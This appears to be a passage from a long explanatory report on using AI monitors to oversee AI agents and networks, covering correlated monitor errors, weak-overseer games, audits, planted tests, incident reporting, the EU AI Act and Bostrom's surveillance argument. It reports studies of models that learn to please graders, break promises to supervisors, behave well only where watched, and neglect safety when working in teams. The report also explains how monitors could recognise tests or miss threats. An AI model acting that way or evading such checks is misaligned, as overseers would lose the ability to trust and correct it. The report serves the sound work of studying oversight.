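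The sweet spot is easy to find for a single network. The water company's system can read logs and suspend accounts, which is useful but far too limited for it to take over anything beyond the accounts. Goertzel's Nanny and the 2024 guardian AI are designed to have authority over the whole world, which puts them beyond the sweet spot. People would then depend on the AI's motivations to keep it from misusing its power. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone" and thinks nobody should enter it without much better methods for shaping what an AI is motivated to do.

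He is not sure that AI will become very useful for safety before it becomes able to disempower humanity. Even if it does, that stage might pass too quickly for anyone to benefit, or people might have plenty of time but fail to get good safety work out of the AI. He also accepts that there is reason to be sceptical of companies that race towards dangerous AI and promise to stop at the last moment.

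### Whether alignment must come first

Some researchers think this plan has its steps in the wrong order. In a 2024 critique quoted by Carlsmith, Leahy and colleagues wrote that people must achieve alignment before they can use AI for such work safely and effectively. They argued that plans that rely on AI to solve alignment assume at some point that the AI is already aligned, without explaining how it became so. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, thought that even human researchers were not yet able to do this work and that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. That would probably require a long pause in AI development.

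Carlsmith replies that refusing AI's help is also risky, because safety work would then fall behind the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI capabilities, unless governments and companies stopped development for a long time. He supports slowing down, but doubts they will manage a sustained global pause.

In his follow-up essay, Carlsmith also suggests a more modest first goal, which is to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. This can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build a safe superintelligence unaided should think they could build this AI too. He would start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and use the results to develop ways of checking the rest.

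The reply is effective against critics who think people could solve alignment alone if they had time, but less so against those who think people couldn't safely build even the human-level researcher. It shows that doing without AI would also be dangerous, but not that any particular AI is trustworthy. The disagreement is largely about how much of the work people can check before the AI becomes dangerous.

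Whether a monitoring AI can be trusted depends heavily on the task. An engineer can test a patch, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but a verdict that no agent in the company is planning anything harmful is much harder to check.

### Why a second model may add little

One obvious precaution is to have a second model check the first, but models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

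*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

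Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity and found the same trend in 130 models. They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models judged that a small Qwen model had answered 71% of questions correctly and that a larger Llama model, made by Meta, had answered 67% correctly. On a multiple-choice version of the test, with known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The bias remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy. A monitoring AI might therefore be too lenient towards agents that reason as it does, even if it doesn't intend to protect them.

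A formula shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of real threats, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, which is zero if the misses are independent. The share of threats that both miss is:

both miss = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁·(1 − p₁)·p₂·(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same factual claims, such as which of two numbers is larger. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those correlations to a hypothetical first monitor that misses 10% of threats.

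| Second monitor | Share it misses | Correlation | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| From a different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| From the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| From the same family, but more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

The second monitor is still well worth having in this example. If an alarm from either monitor is enough to start an investigation, even a second monitor from the same family cuts missed threats by more than half, though the company then has to deal with the false alarms from both. A company that assumed the two monitors made mistakes independently would expect to miss one threat in 100, but it would actually miss three or four. The table also shows that a more accurate monitor from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

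Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in experiments. With one method, choosing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. These experiments tested factual claims rather than cyberattacks, so the overlap for real threats could be higher or lower.

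Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among the nine judges, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to about 2.5. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

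A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

A company can sometimes detect shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true. If two models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. The water company could ask each monitor, in separate questions, whether a login came from the contractor and whether it came from somebody else. But the check misses the most worrying case, in which both monitors consistently give the same wrong answer.

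### When the monitor is the weaker system

A company may trust an older, weaker model more than its newest one because the older model is less able to scheme, so it could use the older model to watch the newer one. How well this works depends on how much the difference in ability limits the older model's monitoring.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker AI overseer would succeed against a stronger system that tries to get past it. They had many models play one another in four oversight games and worked out how skill at each game rose with general ability. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points on a public chatbot leaderboard, which means that people comparing two answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times in eleven.

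| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The debate result is worse than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates also already assume that oversight is split into the best number of stages. In each stage, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer in the next stage. Adding stages narrows the gap in ability between the two models, which makes each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

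As the models improved, debate judges got better while debaters became no more persuasive, and Mafia players' ability to detect a liar improved faster than their ability to lie. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than defenders from greater ability, but mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, not because they hid them better. The outcome therefore depends partly on the task, and a company can choose tasks that favour the overseer, for instance by giving it records the watched agent can't see.

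The percentages are a poor guide to any real system because Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, the models are now old, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a trusted older model can monitor a much stronger one.

### Learning to please the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

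To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

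The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training.

A monitoring AI with this tendency could be unreliable in ways that tests would not reveal. Suppose the water company's engineers rate every alert, and tired engineers give low ratings to alerts that wake them for nothing. A system that has learned to please them will send fewer doubtful alerts at night, and so will fail to report some real threats. It will still do well in a test with known answers, because there correct answers get the best ratings. The agents it watches may also have learned to please graders, and Højmark and colleagues count a monitor as a kind of grader. Such agents might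 behave well only where they expect the monitor to look.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce the tendency, but not how strong the tendency is in released models. Those models normally go through safety training, which these versions of o3 did not. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training will be enough, because there is nothing for it to correct when a model correctly guesses what the grader wants.

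### Teams in which nobody checks

A large monitoring system may consist of several agents, with one reading logs, another judging how serious an alert is and a third preparing the response. These agents may behave badly together even if each behaves well alone.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how to balance lives against money. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

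With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's. The gap for Opus 4.7 was 36 points. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone or how a team behaved on another task.

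Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem after discovering it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, but they explained the results of the news task less well.

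Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did giving them a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A monitoring system could likewise assign one agent to check whether the whole network is safe. A similar role could have helped OpenAI's staff before the Hugging Face attack, when one team knew about the agents' message board and another handled the July alert.

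The study covered only Claude models. It also used only tasks in which more safety meant less of something else, so its results may have little bearing on work in which the two don't conflict.

### Monitors from different developers

Using monitors from several developers makes a company less dependent on any one of them, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests it will improve accuracy only modestly. Choosing monitors by how differently they behave may work better than choosing them by developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for measured diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten benchmarks. The largest improvement was 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the improvement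 was only about 0.2 per 100 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups also left more questions unanswered, because their members disagreed. A monitoring system could send such cases to a person, which is safer than acting on a confident mistake. But disagreement can't reveal an error all the models share, and neither can averaging their scores, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out.

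Using models from different developers may protect more against sabotage than against honest mistakes. A hidden aim that arose by accident in one company's training may not arise in another's, and a model that doesn't share the aim has no reason to hide it. Using different developers protects less if the aim comes from a method they all use, such as reinforcement learning, which could have taught several developers' models to please their graders.

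### Narrow tools

Another remedy is to use tools that have no goals. A program that compares DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences doesn't make plans, so it can't decide to sabotage its work or take over the laboratory. That removes most of the second and third objections but not the first, because a narrow tool can still make mistakes nobody notices and may miss threats unlike those its designers expected.

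Narrow tools can also make the same mistakes as language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two "decision models", which are cheaper and faster than the language models usually used for rubric scoring. Their errors correlated with the language models' errors, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. The paper acknowledges that two tools are too few to judge decision models in general.

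Anthropic's probe, which reads a model's activations, shared relatively few errors with a language model. But Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on two different models and found that the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. Together, these findings suggest pairing a probe with a language model instead of pairing two probes.

A sensible arrangement is to have the capable model advise and give only the narrow tool the authority to act. At the water company, the narrow tool could also limit account suspensions to five an hour, whatever the model recommends. This limits the harm a misaligned model can do by acting, but it doesn't help if the model detects an attack and doesn't report it.

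### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system with the breadth of a general model but no goals. It would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer and taking into account that several theories might fit the data.

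The monitor would estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause serious harm, and a separate mechanism would block the action if the probability exceeded a fixed limit. If the design worked, it would avoid much of the circularity of relying on one AI to guard against another, because the monitor could be very capable without having goals.

Whether Bengio's proposal would work depends mainly on whether developers can train a very capable predictor that doesn't acquire goals. Højmark and colleagues found that training can produce an aim nobody intended, though they studied reinforcement learning on tasks, which is the kind of training Bengio hopes to avoid. People could also misuse an accurate predictor, for instance by asking it which of several attacks would succeed, so the system itself would need protection.

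There would also be too few outcomes to test a Scientist AI's estimates of very rare harms. Small errors in those estimates matter because agents take so many actions. Suppose the mechanism blocks any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day that each have a one in 20,000 chance. Every action would pass, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm that day would be 39%. The limit would therefore have to apply to the agent's total risk over a period, and the predictor would have to judge how the risks of thousands of actions combine.

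## How people can check a system that sees more than they do

A company uses a monitoring AI because its staff can't look at everything, and for the same reason they can't confirm that the system missed nothing. The water company's duty engineer can check an alert against the logs, but if no alerts come in overnight, she has almost nothing to check.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that the usual safeguard of human review fails when officers use general-purpose AI models. When a narrow tool does one technical task, an officer decides whether the result makes sense in context. But a general-purpose model does the officer's own analysis, and checking that properly takes the time and expertise the model was meant to save.

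The argument is convincing for reviewing every case, but people can also oversee a system in other ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three arrangements. People "in the loop" approve each decision, people "on the loop" watch and step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop" set objectives and review overall performance. The water company's engineer is in the loop for disconnecting a station. People can only be over the loop for events the system dismisses, so they tend to discover individual harms late.

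### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice in a military task. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which could be right or wrong, and they could change their answer.

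Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate a rate of 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They think people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, then learn its limits as they find out more. People who were good at the task also relied on the AI less. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong.

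Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore measured how often people followed wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the survey group followed the AI an estimated 18.2% of the time when it was wrong, and the cadets 8.3%. The estimates adjust for differences in practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were volunteers who took the test three years later, so their military training may not explain the gap.

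The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The public's 1,592 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560), so the 45% seems to include people who kept an answer that already matched the advice.

Rejecting correct advice can be as dangerous as following wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because a Patriot missile system made identification errors and its operators habitually relied on its automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite failure in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down.

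The cadet experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. These are the errors that matter most when a monitoring AI raises no alert.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to help people make these judgements. Improving the AI may not solve this problem, as Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

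Professionals may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field.

Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The water company's engineer could record her own verdict on an alert before the system shows its estimate. This takes time, so it is better suited to reviewing old cases than to stopping an attack.

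### Whether a human reviewer gives false comfort

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human reviewer can make things worse. He examined 41 policies that assume people can oversee algorithms reliably, and found that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often made the opposite mistake and overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail.

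Green also objects that a reviewer who can't catch the errors still makes the system look safe. An agency may then adopt a tool it should have rejected, and when the tool causes harm, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of the managers who chose it.

Green cites a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it can't affect the sentence, and that if it can, the court should have examined whether it was accurate and appropriate instead of relying on judges to correct it.

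Green opposes letting algorithms decide alone. He wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from mixed evidence. It cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The water company's engineer would fail the second condition if she had only a four-line summary, and perhaps the third if this were her tenth call of the night. She might fail the fourth if her manager penalised every needless shutdown.

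This reply shows that oversight can work, but not that it usually does, so it supports Green's demand for evidence. His argument is weaker for monitoring in one respect, because a judge can still decide a case if the court rejects a risk score, but a company that rejects a monitoring AI may have nobody watching its network at night.

The water company could collect the evidence itself by slipping 20 wrong recommendations into the ones its engineers review on a copy of the network, where mistakes do no harm. If the engineers approved 19 of them, the company would know that their approval adds very little protection.

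### Auditing the dismissed cases

A company can look for missed threats by having people review a random sample of the cases the system dismissed. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 out of 10 million dismissed cases and find no threat. If a share m of all dismissed cases are really threats, the chance that n random cases include none is:

chance of finding none = (1 − m)^n

If 0.1% of the cases the system cleared were threats, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A company that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%. But if the system cleared 10 million cases, it could still have missed up to 10,000 threats.

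By a shortcut called the *rule of three*, if a random sample of n cases contains no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the formula above. For small m, (1 − m)^n is close to e^(−m·n), which falls to 5% when m·n equals ln 20, or about 3.00. The table applies the rule to larger and smaller audits, assuming five minutes per review.

| Cases reviewed, with no threat found | Upper limit on the share that are threats | Possible misses among 10 million | Hours of review |
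|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 250 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 25,000 |

Even the largest of these audits is a poor test for very rare threats. The network in the earlier false-alarm example had ten real threats among 10 million events a day. If the system missed all ten, a random audit of 3,000 of that day's events would have a 0.3% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of 300,000 would have a 26% chance. Random audits are much better at finding common mistakes, such as dismissing every login from a supplier whose passwords criminals have stolen.

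If one of the 3,000 cases turned out to be a missed threat, the company would learn much more. Its best estimate would be about 3,300 missed threats among the 10 million, and it could be 95% confident that there were at least 170.

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every threat they see. If they recognise only half, the upper limit after an audit of 3,000 cases that finds no threats doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 possible misses. Reviewers who know that the system dismissed a case may also be more likely to agree with the dismissal. The company can reduce this problem by mixing confirmed attacks into the sample and hiding the system's verdicts.

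The company could also concentrate on the 10,000 dismissed cases that the system rated most suspicious. If reviewers checked 3,000 of these at random and found no threats, the full 10,000 would probably contain at most about ten. But the reviewers would learn nothing about the other 9.99 million cases, which would include any threat that the system had badly misjudged. They should therefore spend some of their time on a sample of all the dismissed cases.

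### Planting test threats

Because real threats are rare, testers can plant harmless imitations and count how many the system flags. If they stage 300 attacks and it flags them all, they can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than 1% of such attacks.

This 1% is a share of threats, while the audit's 0.1% was a share of dismissed cases, so the planted tests set a much tighter limit on missed threats. At ten real threats a day, a 1% miss rate would mean missing one every ten days.

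But the result applies only to threats like those planted. Suppose a share u of real attacks are of another kind, and the system might miss all of these. The upper limit on the share of all attacks that it misses is then:

1% × (1 − u) + 100% × u

If u is 20%, the limit is 20.8%. Nobody knows the true value of u, and it rises as attackers adapt.

Testers can plant a wider variety of attacks, but they will then have less evidence about each kind. If they divide 300 tests equally among 30 methods, they have only ten tests of each. If the system catches all ten, testers can be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 26% of attacks by that method. It also helps if outsiders who haven't seen the earlier tests design some of the attacks.

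The tests must also look real. A misaligned monitoring AI that could recognise tests might catch every planted attack and ignore some real ones. Testers should run tests at ordinary times, on the real network where that is safe, and keep the list of tests where the system can't read it.

Planted tests can help keep people alert too. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add an image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag and record whether the screener notices. The water company could include a few staged attacks in the cases its engineers review each week.

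### Logs, reasons and outside auditors

Audits and planted tests show how often a system fails, but investigators also need records to find out why. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published a draft framework for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), members would report incidents and near misses in confidence so that others could learn from them. SAFE is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety.

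Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft rules. Members would report any case in which an AI system accessed another organisation's systems without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorised. They would have to keep the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, among other records. They would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, file a confidential report within four business days and, where appropriate, publish the facts within 30 days. They would give an update on repairs within 90 days. Believing the target was a simulation would not excuse a company from reporting.

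The main weakness of incident reporting as a check on a monitoring AI is that if the system misses an intruder and nobody else notices, there is no report. The water company would therefore also need to record which cases its system dismissed and what evidence the system had at the time.

Companies also have reasons not to report what they notice. Axios notes that the draft gives no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. Public reports often lack the detail needed to explain a failure because they leave out sensitive records, such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

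Laws don't yet fill these gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Mills reported that the Trump administration's framework for the most powerful models had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must keep, require reports of near misses, and test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

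A second check is to have the system give a reason for each decision. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The water company should therefore prefer reasons that somebody can verify. "This looks like routine maintenance" sounds reassuring but is too vague to verify. A simple program could check thousands of specific statements a day, such as "work order 4471 covers this login". But even a true statement may not be why the system dismissed the case, and an intruder might have forged the work order.

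Outside auditors have less reason than the company or the vendor to overlook a failure. METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, found gaps. But auditors depend on the access a company gives them, and their findings can become outdated when the company changes the model or the network. They can also miss rare failures when they check only a sample of the activity. GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that the EU's rules don't require them, though OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack.

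### People who keep practising

All of these checks need people who can still recognise an attack. Green cites research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause skills to decline. Using language models may also keep people from noticing that their skills are declining. A study cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

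The water company could have each engineer investigate five cases a week without the AI and then compare their verdicts with the AI's. At 30 minutes a case, the time Elastic gives for a manual investigation, this would take each engineer two and a half hours a week. The comparison would also reveal some of the system's mistakes.

Reviewing five ordinary logins a week won't prepare anyone for an attack with thousands of actions, so some practice cases should be reconstructions of serious incidents. The practice hours are also an obvious target for budget cuts, especially if the system has gone a year without a known mistake.

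### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

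In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They note that the developer has the duty to make people aware of automation bias, even though the bias also depends on working conditions at the organisation that uses the system. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to show that a reviewer deferred to the machine instead of independently agreeing with it, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Awareness may not help much anyway. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

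As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as some in policing and critical infrastructure. In July the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. Police systems have no general exemption. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

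Many monitoring AIs in ordinary companies may also fall outside Article 14. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, but the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. If the water company's system only looked for intruders, Article 14 would probably not apply. It might apply if the system also shut down pumps to protect households from contaminated water.

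## Who runs the monitoring and who is watched

The water company watches only its own network, and its contractors know that it logs their work. A system that looked for threats across a whole country would have to watch people who never agreed to be watched, and its operator would learn a great deal about them. The EU AI Act exempts national security uses, which include many of the cases where this matters most.

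### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for watching everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which also inspired the guardian AI proposed in 2024. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck, not good policy.

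Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead build one from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Scientists could not keep the secret for long, and governments could not remove all the glass and batteries. Punishment would not deter what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

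The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate on vital security matters, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

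Some vulnerabilities involve countries rather than lone attackers. For example, a new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, and watching citizens would do little to prevent a first strike. Bostrom therefore concludes that protecting against vulnerabilities in general would require strong global governance as well as extremely effective policing.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI classifies the wearer's activity in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who judges it and can ask for an explanation or dispatch a drone or the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

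Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear danger might be too late, because building such a system takes years and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to fully activate it.

### Reservations and objections

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow alternatives. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as monitoring certain biology laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make all synthetic DNA.

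The Panopticon would also need to be very accurate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. He thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. Suppose a system has roughly that ratio, with 1% of its alarms correct, and catches 99% of plotters. It would catch 7,920 plotters, accuse about 784,000 innocent people and miss 80 plotters, each able to destroy a city. Even that performance would require a false positive rate below 0.01%, about a ninth of the lowest rate that Reflection AI measured for its hacking probe.

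*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a published reply to Bostrom, argues that few people want a global catastrophe. But some "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that by default devastate the civilisation that invents them, would need only one such person. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%. The reply also questions whether technological development must continue, which is a more direct challenge. Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but he doubts that the world could give up technological development in general.

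In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a "global security elite" would be in charge and would pursue its own interests in humanity's name, within the existing hierarchy of states. They also cite Cremer and Kemp's objection that Bostrom confuses risks with threats. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain, so emergency powers against every risk might never end.

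Surveillance might even create the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. If the Panopticon doubled the number of plotters, it would miss 160 instead of 80. His main example, though, is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

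Ćirković would rather map which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers could recognise technologies that could destroy civilisation and avoid developing them. AI forecasting tools might help with this. The map would need careful protection because it would also show attackers where to look.

### Depending on one company

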